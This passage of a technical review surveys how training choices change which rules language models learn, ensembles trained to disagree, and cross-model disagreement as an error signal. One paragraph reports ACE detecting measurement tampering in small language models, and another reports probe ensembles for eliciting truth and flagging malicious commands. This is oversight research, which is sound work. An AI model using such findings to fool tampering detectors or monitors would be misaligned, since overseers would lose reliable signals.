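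Mixed data made the outcome depend on the seed. In the question task, when about 10% of the copied sentences were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded, some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and more runs than usual never settled. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by testing accuracy on unfamiliar statements every 2,000 steps:

TV = (1/T) Σₜ |accuracyₜ − accuracyₜ₋₁|

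T is the number of checkpoints, so TV is the average change from one checkpoint to the next. Stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mix. Unstable runs swung between the two rules while their accuracy on familiar data stayed level, so a developer watching only that accuracy would have missed the swings.

More varied sentence structures also helped models adopt a general rule, but not necessarily the right one. With fewer than five structures among the centre-embedded sentences, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, models reliably learned the general hierarchical rule. When 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching, greater variety in the remaining 1% led models to commit to the linear rule instead.

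Zhao and colleagues found that models trained from a few of the random seeds still learned the linear rule when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, and they suggest that too little variety may be a reason. Both studies used tiny artificial vocabularies and six-layer models with roughly 20 million weights. Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models or to models that learn many tasks at once.

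### Optimisers and sources of text

Larger experiments point to the same importance of data, but they measure loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, asked whether changing the optimiser makes a model better at some texts than at others, or equally better at all of them. If the improvement is uniform, the losses of two models θ and θ′ differ by the same constant C on every piece of text d:

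L(θ, d) − L(θ′, d) = C

Researchers trained models of 124 million, 0.7 billion and 4.5 billion weights on web text with six optimisers, including Adam, the usual choice, and Muon, a newer one. At 124 million weights, the losses of the Adam and Muon models differed by about 0.07 on nearly all of 20,480 batches of held-out text. The other optimisers, different initial weights, several attention layer designs and halving the network's width also produced differences that were nearly uniform across batches, but cutting the width to a twelfth did not.

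Changing the source of the training text had a much less uniform effect. Different web texts were hard for a model trained on scientific papers or computer code than for one trained on web text, even with the same optimiser. This is partly expected, because the test text resembled only one model's training text. The differences between designs and optimisers also became less uniform when Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on web text on papers and code.

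Two models whose losses differ by a constant can still follow different rules. In the question task, a model that follows the linear rule and one that follows the hierarchical rule could have the same loss on every familiar example. Zhang and colleagues also averaged loss over batches of text, which can hide differences on individual words like those Fehlauer and colleagues found between seeds.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) presents the choice of optimiser as a source of different behaviour, reporting that Muon copes better than Adam with unfamiliar text. In its robustness tests on a medium-sized GPT model, Muon's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was lower in every column of the results table, for example 33.05 against 34.87 and 30.42 against 32.01. The ratio of Muon's perplexity to Adam's was close to 0.95 throughout, which corresponds to an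 almost constant difference in loss of about 0.05. A uniformly better model would therefore explain these figures at least as well as one that follows different rules.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) offers a stronger hint that the solutions differ. Its experiments trace a path of intermediate weights between a model trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and one trained with Muon. On familiar text, the intermediate models' losses stay close to the weighted average of the two original models' losses. On unfamiliar text, their losses fall below that average, which suggests that the two original models learned different things that can be usefully combined. However, an intermediate model can beat the average without beating the better of the two originals. This test doesn't identify any rule either.

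### Network design and initial weights

Network design can change which rule a model follows. Mészáros and colleagues showed this for the LSTM, Mamba and the Transformer in experiments with artificial languages, and Zhao and colleagues showed it for depth. Zhao and colleagues' three-layer models scored around 70% on unfamiliar questions because they applied neither rule consistently, whereas most six-layer models consistently applied one. In another experiment, networks learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, and then had to produce sequences of 60. Every one-layer network failed, however wide, despite near-perfect accuracy at the practised lengths.

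Initial weights can override some of these differences. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, compared four network designs that started either from random weights or from weights chosen by meta-learning, a procedure that practises learning itself. A network with weights θ takes one learning step on a few examples of a task:

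θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss on those examples, and α sets the size and direction of the step for each weight. An outer round of training then adjusts θ and α so that θ′ does well on further examples of the same task. After training on many tasks, the starting weights favour the kinds of rule those tasks share.

In one experiment, the networks learned concepts such as "red and square" from five labelled pictures. Starting from random weights, the four designs reached between 63.5% and 71.7% accuracy after 200 steps. With meta-learned weights, they reached between 82.3% and 85.8% after one step, so the gap between the best and worst designs shrank from about 8 points to 3.5.

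Meta-learning did not always shrink the gap between designs. On handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets, it reduced the Transformer's gap to the convolutional network, a design made for images, from 62 points to 5. But the LSTM reached only 26%, which left the best and worst designs as far apart as before. A strong preference learned from one set of tasks can also be worse than a weak one when the tasks change. After meta-learning on arithmetic with remainders for divisors up to 20, every design failed on divisors from 21 to 40. Given all 100 numbers in the range, an LSTM with meta-learned weights had an average squared error of 113, compared with 22 for one that started from random weights and took ten steps.

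These 430 models were small and did not learn language. Bencomo and colleagues measured accuracy or error but did not test which rule each network used. The results still show that a network's design alone doesn't determine its inductive bias.

Activation functions have received more attention in language models. In the study that compared GeLU with ReLU, Teney and colleagues also let the functions adapt to the data. Each function was a line with bends at 64 learned points. They tuned two such functions on one dataset, froze them, and used them to train new models from scratch. Across 6,000 models with 40 to 120 million weights, for each of the seven datasets tested, functions tuned for that dataset improved learning on it. Functions tuned on English text generally worked well for other English text and for code, while those tuned on mathematics did worse than standard ones on language.

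The tuned functions improved accuracy even when most of the network was untrained. Teney and colleagues froze all of a four-layer network's weights at random values except those that represent the input and output symbols. Accuracy on mathematics questions was 22.3% with standard functions and 39.5% with tuned ones. But the held-out test data came from the same source as the training data, so the results don't establish whether the tuned functions changed the rules the network learned.

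Two related studies come closer to showing a change in rules. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that designs tuned for particular algorithmic tasks generalised much better and varied less between seeds. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that different learned activation functions could steer an image network towards different features when several were available as shortcuts. This is direct evidence that an activation function can affect which feature a network uses, but it doesn't come from language models.

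### Training objectives

The training objective can determine whether a model generalises by the linear or the hierarchical rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five datasets. Only language modelling, in which the model predicts each successive word, consistently led Transformers to generalise hierarchically. The researchers also found that a single trained network contained one part that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule. Both parts persisted throughout training, even when the whole network mostly followed one rule. The rule a model appears to use may therefore be only the strongest of several it has learned.

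The researchers think the Transformers preferred hierarchical rules because those rules were simpler. Hierarchical grammars that fit the data are often simpler than grammars without nested structure. When the researchers built a case where the simpler explanation was not hierarchical, the Transformers did not generalise hierarchically. On this account, the objective and the data together determine which rule is easiest to learn.

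Masked diffusion is a newer alternative to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden words and writes by revealing a text in any order. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The autoregressive model's performance on held-out text peaked at step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving when training ended at step 20,000.

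Vicentino then generated 1,000 texts with each model. The ordinary model began 99.8% of its texts with "Once", and only 3.3% of its texts had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's. The difference in variety was much smaller across the full texts, where unique word pairs made up 27.5% of all pairs for the ordinary model and 29.7% for the diffusion model.

The openings may differ because the diffusion model was producing passages cut from anywhere in its training text instead of stories from their beginning. One of its published samples suggests this because it has "Once upon a time" in the middle. The diffusion model also had 32% more weights and a different sampling procedure, including a penalty for repetition, and there was only one seed of each model. Vicentino did not test either model on unfamiliar data, so the comparison can't show whether the two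 kinds of model learn different rules.

### Fine-tuning and other post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or rewarding good answers through reinforcement learning. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs show that the fine-tuning seed alone can change how a model handles unfamiliar sentences. In Yang and Park's experiment with cities, however, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. They fine-tuned seven of their models with 14 seeds each, and only models near the boundary between success and failure varied much. BERT may have been near a similar boundary on McCoy and colleagues' test, but that is a guess.

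Fine-tuning also did not easily make up for relations missing from the pretraining data. Yang and Park pretrained some models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and these models formed two separate internal maps. Fine-tuning on statements that connected the two groups did not join the maps, and none of 25 runs generalised to questions that mixed the two groups. But training such a model to imitate the internal activity of one that had seen both groups together raised its accuracy well above chance.

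How well a model's accuracy on familiar questions predicts its accuracy on mixed ones depends on the fine-tuning method. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models in the city experiment reached a median of 89% on familiar questions, even though some couldn't handle mixed ones. When Yang and Park limited how quickly the models' internal activity could change, models with poor maps could no longer fit even the familiar questions. Accuracy on familiar questions then ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

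The evidence on reinforcement learning is about whether models make the same errors, not which rules they follow. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with three small models, reinforcement learning made the models' errors slightly less correlated. The models may have adopted different rules, or they may have applied the same rule but made different mistakes.

### Which effects researchers have shown

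The table lists tests that distinguish between rules separately from tests that measure only loss or accuracy. Sizes are approximate and refer to language models unless stated otherwise.

| Choice | Score on familiar data | Rule used on unfamiliar data | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Usually similar | Can change completely | Rules: 20 million weights; accuracy on unfamiliar questions: 410 million |
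| Fine-tuning seed | Similar in BERT | Reliance on word overlap varied widely | 110 million |
| Mix of training sentences | All 100% in the question task | Can change completely | 20 million |
| Depth or type of network | Sometimes similar | Changes in artificial tasks | 20 million or less |
| Objective | Not always comparable | Changes in grammar tasks | Small Transformers |
| Activation function | Improves when tuned | Shown only in image networks | Scores: 120 million |
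| Optimiser | Nearly uniform shift in loss | Not shown | Loss: 4.5 billion |
| Masked diffusion | Not comparable | Not shown | 160 million |
| Reinforcement learning | Depends on the task | Not shown | Small models |

The evidence is strongest for training data as a cause of different rules, because changing the data mix reliably switched models trained from dozens of random seeds from one rule to the other. The random seed has an equally clear effect, but mainly when two rules fit the data about equally well. Two of today's leading models may follow different rules because their developers used different optimisers or post-training, but this is an assumption. The clearest demonstrations come from models thousands of times smaller, on tasks where researchers knew both rules in advance.

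## Training models to disagree on purpose

Ordinary training choices, such as the random seed, leave it to chance whether two models learn different rules. Since 2022, researchers have trained ensembles with a loss that rewards disagreement. The members are trained to be right on labelled, familiar examples and to differ from each other on unlabelled, unfamiliar ones. If this works, each member learns a different rule that fits the training data, and the developer can then use a few labels to identify the intended rule.

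### Fitting the same labels with different rules

Two groups published versions of this idea at about the same time. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. It trains one network with several heads, which are small output layers that each make their own prediction from the network's shared internal activity. The loss is:

loss = Σᵢ L(ŷᵢ, y) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

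L is head i's error on the labelled examples. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples, which measures how much knowing one prediction helps in guessing the other. The last term penalises a head whose mix of predictions on the unlabelled examples differs from an expected mix p(y), such as the mix of labels in the training data. The λs are the weights on the penalties.

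In the toy example of film and restaurant reviews, suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of all four kinds of review and the first head has learned the sentiment rule.

| Second head's answers on the unlabelled reviews | Heads disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sentiment rule | 0% | 1 bit |
| Are always the opposite of the first head's | 100% | 1 bit |
| Follow the topic rule | 50% | 0 |

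If both heads follow the sentiment rule, they fit the labels perfectly, but the mutual information is as high as it can be. Changing the second head's answers on praise for films or complaints about restaurants would raise its error on the labelled examples, so it has to change its answers on the conflicting reviews instead. Once it has changed all of them, it follows the topic rule and the penalty is zero.

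Lee, Yao and Finn point out that a head that always contradicts another uses exactly the same features, so a simpler loss that only rewarded different answers would not ensure that the heads use different features. The mutual information term penalises such a head as heavily as a copy. That term alone would still allow a head to give every unlabelled review the same label, since a constant answer carries no information about another head's answers. The last term is there to prevent this.

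The other method, D-BAT, comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains separate networks one after another, because training them together proved unstable. The first learns from the labels in the usual way. The second learns from the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled input:

A = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

Here p₁(0) is the probability the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two networks would disagree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. If the first network gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 for a favourable restaurant review, the penalty is 1.71 when the second does the same and 0.20 when the second instead gives label 0 a probability of 0.9.

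Pagliardini and colleagues derive this training method from a worst case. They assume that some rule is right on both the training data and the unfamiliar data. The first network's error on the unfamiliar data then can't exceed its largest possible disagreement with a rule that fits the training data. A second network, trained to disagree with the first as much as possible, estimates this limit without new labels. The limit can be very loose. On the conflicting reviews, it is 100% both for a topic network, which is always wrong there, and for a sentiment network, which is always right.

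### Choosing a member with a few labels

The training data doesn't identify the right head, so choosing it requires new information. DivDis collects labels for the unlabelled inputs where the heads' predictions differ most and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In the toy example, one label on a favourable restaurant review would be enough. Lee, Yao and Finn also suggest having a person inspect which part of an input each head relies on. This requires no new labels, but the person must know which part matters.

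The main test of DivDis used Waterbirds, a set of images in which the background is a misleading cue. The training data left out the exceptions, so every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The unlabelled images included all four combinations of bird and background. On the combination each method handled worst, DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels to choose between them, had an accuracy of 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%, and using labels to choose its better member raised this only to 36.0%. The gain therefore came from training the heads to differ, because neither member of the ordinary ensemble had learned a good rule for the labels to select.

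DivDis also did well on a natural change in the data, detecting tumours with 90.4% accuracy in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. The best of five other methods that used unlabelled images reached 86.7%. DivDis was less successful on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Another method, JTT, reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it with labels for the misleading cue, but 40.6% without them.

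### How much disagreement to ask for

Both methods assume something about how often the right rules conflict. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the mix rate. In the toy example, it is the share of unlabelled reviews on which sentiment and topic give different labels. At a mix rate of 50%, the two rules have zero mutual information and DivDis has the right target. At 10%, they agree on most reviews and share 0.53 bits of mutual information, so the heads could lower their penalty by disagreeing on reviews where both rules give the same answer. At 100%, the rules are exact opposites, and DivDis penalises them as if they were identical. D-BAT has the right target only at 100%, because it trains for disagreement on every unlabelled input.

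ACE trains the heads to disagree only on selected inputs. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose there are two heads, a bound of 10% and 100 unlabelled reviews. ACE finds the five reviews most likely to be labelled 0 by the first head and 1 by the second, and the five most likely to get the opposite labels. It then trains the heads to give those labels with more confidence and leaves out the other 90. This can turn small initial differences between the heads into separate rules. As long as the bound doesn't exceed the true mix rate, the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible loss.

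Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of images or text in which two cues always matched during training. They varied the mix rate from 10% to 100%, and the results largely followed the theory. DivDis had its best results at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%. ACE with a bound of 50% beat the other methods at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. D-BAT's median accuracy was low throughout. The researchers think this is because its first network tends to learn a blend of the two cues when neither is much simpler, which leaves the second network without a clear rule to disagree with.

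They also used the original version of Waterbirds, whose training data includes a few waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. One head should learn to recognise the bird and the other the background.

| Method | Birds: accuracy on the worst combination | Backgrounds: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 50% | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| DivDis | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
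| One ordinary network | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 68.7% |

The gap between ACE and DivDis on birds is smaller than the variation between runs. The gap on backgrounds is much clearer, and suggests that ACE's second head learned a recognisable rule while DivDis's learned something vaguer.

Choosing the bound is still a problem. Daniels and colleagues propose raising it until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse, but they set the threshold for "noticeably" knowing the test results.

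The researchers also tested ACE on two small language models, CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B. The task was to tell whether a good outcome was real or someone had tampered with the measurements. In the trusted training data, the measurements always matched reality. About 10% of the untrusted cases involved tampering, and ACE had no labels for any of them, tampered or not. On one dataset, ACE's AUROC was within about 0.01 of the best method's. On a dataset of generated stories, the best method was a probe trained to find evidence of tampering, which scored 0.961. ACE scored lower than the probe but clearly beat DivDis and the simpler baselines. ACE had two useful hints, since its 10% bound was close to the true rate and the researchers told it that tampering happens only when the real outcome is bad.

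### Using hard training examples instead

For a large and varied dataset, it may be unclear what unfamiliar data should look like. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, therefore ask models to disagree on hard examples from the training data itself. They multiply a D-BAT-style penalty for each example n by a weight:

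αₙ = (ensemble's loss on example n) / (average loss in the batch)²

A batch is the group of examples the network processes in one step. If the average loss is 2, an example with a loss of 4 has a weight of 1. Later in training, when the average has fallen to 0.5, an example with a loss of 1, which is also twice the average, has a weight of 4. The pressure to disagree is therefore weak until the ensemble has learned enough for its errors to usefully indicate which examples are hard. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of each model.

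Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles on ImageNet, more than a million labelled photographs, and tested them on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. A single model scored 37.9%, and averaging five models trained with their method scored 43.0%. With 50 models, the method scored 50.6%, against 38.8% for models that differed only in random seed and 42.5% for models trained with varied settings. DivDis and a version of D-BAT, which used another set of unusual pictures as unlabelled data, scored 36.3% and 37.8% with five models, no better than the single model.

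### When the disagreement is arbitrary

Members can satisfy a loss of this kind with rules that differ but make no sense. Suppose two heads in the toy example label the familiar kinds of review correctly, and so fit every training label, but sort the conflicting reviews by length. Among those reviews, one head answers 1 for short ones and 0 for long ones, and the other does the reverse. If half the reviews of each kind are short, the heads' mutual information is zero and each predicts both labels equally often, so their DivDis loss is exactly as low as that of the sentiment and topic rules. But each head is right on only half of the conflicting reviews, so no number of labels could select a good one.

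Whether a network learns sentiment and topic or something like length depends on its inductive bias. The length heads need a more complicated rule, because they have to detect a conflicting review before they can treat it differently, and networks tend to learn simpler rules. The disagreement loss relies on this tendency even though it pushes at least one head away from the simplest rule. Daniels and colleagues call this dependence a fundamental limitation of ACE, since members can disagree using unrelated features as long as they do well on the labelled data.

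Rubinstein and colleagues counted how many different answers the five models in an ensemble gave to each picture. In an extreme case, one ensemble averaged 5.00 on both slightly corrupted ImageNet pictures and the ordinary test pictures. Five models that differed only in seed averaged 1.09 on the corrupted pictures. When five models give five different answers, at most one can be right, so the models in the first ensemble had an average accuracy of at most about 20% on the ordinary pictures, while a single standard model scores 85.4%.

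The researchers had selected that ensemble for how well it detected corrupted pictures using a finer measure of diversity, which was still slightly higher for those pictures than for ordinary ones. A second ensemble, selected to detect kinds of object that ImageNet lacks, came much closer to the intended pattern, with its members giving an average of 1.36 different answers on ordinary pictures and more than 4 on pictures of the new kinds of object. The same loss can therefore produce useful or useless disagreement depending on its settings, and a high count of different answers doesn't show which kind it is.

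### Many heads without a disagreement loss

Hypothesis reweighting (HyRe) produces heads that differ without pushing them apart during training. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) put 100 heads on one reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. They add the output of a fixed random network to each head, so the heads start out different and tend to stay different as they all fit the same data. The extra heads increase the size of a model with 2 billion weights by only 0.03%.

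Where DivDis keeps one head, HyRe weights all of them by their errors on a few labelled examples from the new task:

wₖ ∝ exp(−number of errors by head k)

A head with one error gets about 7.4 times (e²) the weight of a head with three. This weighting suits preferences because people who want different things from a chatbot can both be right, and a plain average merges their views into one.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, the collection of response pairs used in the earlier comparison of model judges. The labels are per task.

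| Version | 2 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe with 1 label | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe with 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe with 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, chosen with the test answers | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The gains over the original models are modest, at 1.3 and 1.0 points with ten labels. The last row shows that the heads contained more useful variety than ten labels could exploit. But on four datasets where the inputs had changed, such as satellite images, reweighting did no better than equal weights. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that none of the heads had learned what those tasks required. The method also doesn't guarantee that the heads will stay different, and if they all converge on one rule, reweighting has no effect.

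### Forced diversity in language models

Most of these successes involve images or a choice between two labels. A language model predicts the next token out of thousands, and there may be no pair of clear cues to separate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tests whether forced diversity helps language models. Unlike DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, its methods don't use unlabelled examples of unfamiliar data, because developers may not know in advance what a model will face.

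Yunis began with pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Both halves predict the label perfectly in training, and ordinary networks use only the digit. He trained networks one after another and prevented each from using the most important directions in the weights of the earlier ones. The later networks relied on the photographs, and swapping cars for trucks made them wrong more than 70% of the time.

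This method barely helped with larger image networks. Yunis trained ten networks on ImageNet and measured how well a simple classifier could use their combined internal activity to sort pictures from CIFAR-100, a different image dataset. Ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights reached 29.8%, compared with 25.1% for a single network four times as wide. Blocking earlier directions raised the ten networks' score only to 30.4%. He found that the networks had probably relearned the same features in a different arrangement.

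He then penalised similarity directly, using a measure called CKA. CKA compares which pictures in a batch each network represents as alike, so rearranging the same features doesn't lower the score. Accuracy rose to 35.7%.

For the language experiment, Yunis trained small Transformers on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which uses similar words but covers different topics. An ensemble of six predicted the Wikipedia text better than a single model three times as wide that took similar computation to train, though the ensemble was slightly worse on the stories. Those six models differed only by chance, so Yunis next tried four ways of making the members differ more.

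| How the members differ | Versions tried | Loss on Wikipedia (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| By chance only | 1 | 7.68 |
| Penalty for similar internal activity (CKA) | 5 | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different output probabilities | 3 | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| Extra weight on tokens an earlier model got wrong | 2 | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| Extra weight on tokens an earlier model was unsure of | 2 | 7.65 |

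The uncertainty on most of these figures is 0.01 to 0.03, and Yunis finds no significant improvement over chance differences. Weighting members by their uncertainty or their distance from the group didn't help either.

Yunis argues that CKA failed because the language models satisfied the penalty without changing what they computed. In his explanation, predicting text takes up much more of a network's capacity than sorting pictures into classes, which leaves less room for a different solution. He supports this by comparing the models' gradients, which show how each would adjust to reduce its prediction errors. In the image networks, the penalty made both internal activity and gradients less alike. In the language models, it changed only the internal activity, and the gradients stayed about as similar as before. This is good evidence that the penalty didn't work as intended, but weaker evidence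 that limited capacity was the reason.

Yunis's explanations for the other three failures are more tentative. A reward for different outputs applies even when the earlier model was right, so it can push a later model towards mistakes. Extra weight on difficult tokens may go to tokens that no model could predict. The difficult examples may also already determine most of what a model learns from the full dataset, so emphasising them would lead to much the same solution. Yunis suggests looking for subsets of the data that would teach different solutions, but he has no general way to find them.

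The experiment doesn't show whether DivDis or ACE would work for next-token prediction, because Yunis didn't reward disagreement on unfamiliar text. The test may also have been insensitive. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, 7.68 is equivalent to guessing among more than 2,000 equally likely tokens, so all the ensembles predicted Wikipedia very poorly.

### Ensembles of probes when nobody has labels

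Choosing the right member still takes a few labels, and these may not exist for questions that people can't answer. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model's best judgement of what is true without any labels for the task. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme tested two ways to make this more reliable. One is to combine unsupervised methods with training on an easier task that does have labels. The other is to use an ensemble of unsupervised predictors, in the hope that at least one will track the truth.

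The members of this ensemble were probes of the internal activity of a single model, usually Llama 3.1 8B. For each claim, the researchers recorded the model's activity with a "true" answer appended and again with a "false" one, and each probe scored the difference along one direction. They used 128 or 256 probes, with directions that were either random or the principal components of these differences. Principal components are the directions in which the differences vary most, each at right angles to the others, so an ensemble built from them is diverse by construction, without any disagreement loss.

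The probes were combined in two ways. In consensus weighting, a probe that agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples gets a weight of 1, and any other probe gets −1, which reverses its answers. The second method also weights each probe by its AUROC on an easy labelled task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 gets about 20 times the weight of one at 0.5.

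The clearest success came on LIAR, a set of political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When prompted to judge whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

On online comments, the ensembles' answers matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better, even though the prompt asked about explicitness. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the two solutions, although the professor's choice was right only half the time. A summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that ensembles help occasionally but not reliably.

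Ensembles also performed poorly when the unlabelled data contained few or no examples of what they were supposed to find. The researchers trained them on sets of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, then tested how well they ranked malicious commands above safe ones. No ensemble exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. One probe trained only on the easy number task reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

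Canavan and colleagues measured all of these failures with labels they had kept out of training. A task that people can't check would have no such labels, so an ensemble that had learned political leaning instead of truth could go unnoticed.

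## Using a second model's disagreement to flag wrong answers

Most people who use language models can't train them to disagree, but they can put the same question to two released models. It is easier to ask one model the question several times and measure how often it gives the same answer, which is called self-consistency. A model that is guessing tends to change its answer, so low self-consistency is a useful warning.

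### Why self-consistency misses confident errors

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with high probability and repeats when asked again. Taking more samples doesn't expose it, because the extra samples only measure the model's own preferences more precisely. A proof in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) makes this exact for majority votes. Suppose a question has K possible answers, and the model gives the right one more often than any wrong one, by a margin of at least Δ. Then after n samples:

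P(the right answer fails to win the vote) ≤ (K − 1) · e^(−nΔ²/2)

The margin depends on the model and the question, so taking more samples doesn't change it. If a wrong answer is the model's most likely one, the margin is negative, and more samples only make that answer more certain to win the majority.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers matched, and on 48% of those questions the repeated answer was wrong. That error rate is probably not typical, because some of the answer keys look wrong and the accuracies are low throughout. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58% on 48 of the questions, whereas *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists the same model at 94.2% on GPQA. The study's comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini is more reliable. The smaller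 model repeated itself less and was about as accurate, so the larger model's greater consistency did not reflect greater knowledge. Some of the repetition came from the order of the options. When the options for 48 questions were reordered, the content of GPT-4.1's most frequent answer stayed the same on only 56% of them.

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them and how much probability it gives to their tokens. Each combination leaves different methods that could detect the error:

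| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Repeated sampling, or a second model | Only a second model |
| Low token probability | Any of the three | Token probability, or a second model |

Confident errors belong in the top right cell. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a model's disagreement with itself detected errors that varied across samples with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but repeated errors with only 0.34 to 0.55, across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The contrast is partly built in, because the study sorts the errors with nearly the same statistic it uses to detect them.

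### Scoring an answer with a second model

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model without having it write anything. One model, the generator, answers a question x with the tokens y₁ to y_T. The other, the verifier, processes the question and the answer together in a single pass, which gives its probability p_v for every possible token at each position. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) measures how improbable the actual answer is under the verifier:

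CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p_v(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability at those positions, whatever the generator wrote:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p_v(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p_v(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In the paper's example, a generator gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. If the year is one token and the verifier gives 1941 a probability of 0.95 and 1942 a probability of 0.05, CMP is 1/0.05, or 20, and CME is 0.2. If the verifier instead spreads its probability evenly over twenty years, including 1942, CMP is still 20 but CME rises to 3.0. A high CMP can therefore mean either that the verifier gives a different answer a high probability or that it gives no answer a high probability, and CME helps to distinguish the two cases.

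Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion weights on up to 2,000 questions from each benchmark. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, TriviaQA has trivia questions with or without a passage to consult, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting the generator's wrong answers.

| Warning score | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
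|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | 0.595 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| Generator's own perplexity | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.533 |
| CMP | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, CMP flagged wrong answers much better than the model's own entropy did. When Qwen-7B checked Qwen-0.5B, the smaller model's accuracy was 74 percentage points higher on the fifth of questions with the lowest CMP than on the fifth with the highest. Sorting by the smaller model's own entropy gave a difference of 23 points. When Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B, CMP on questions that only OLMo got wrong was about nine times its average in the other cases, including those where both models were wrong. OLMo's own entropy was nearly the same in every case.

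On TriviaQA, the generator's own entropy was a good warning of wrong answers, and a second model added little on average. CME was slightly better than the generator's entropy with a passage and worse without one. CMP can also penalise a correct answer if the verifier would have worded it differently.

The gains on GSM8K were modest, and one reason may be that CMP averages over a long solution. If the verifier gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, CMP is 1.11. Lowering one crucial token to 0.01 raises CMP only to 1.16. But scoring only the final number did worse, with an average AUROC of 0.618 across eight pairs of models, against 0.663 for the whole solution. The verifier reads that number after the generator's working, so it may give a fairly high probability to a wrong result that follows from an earlier mistake.

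### Whether the second model should be different or better

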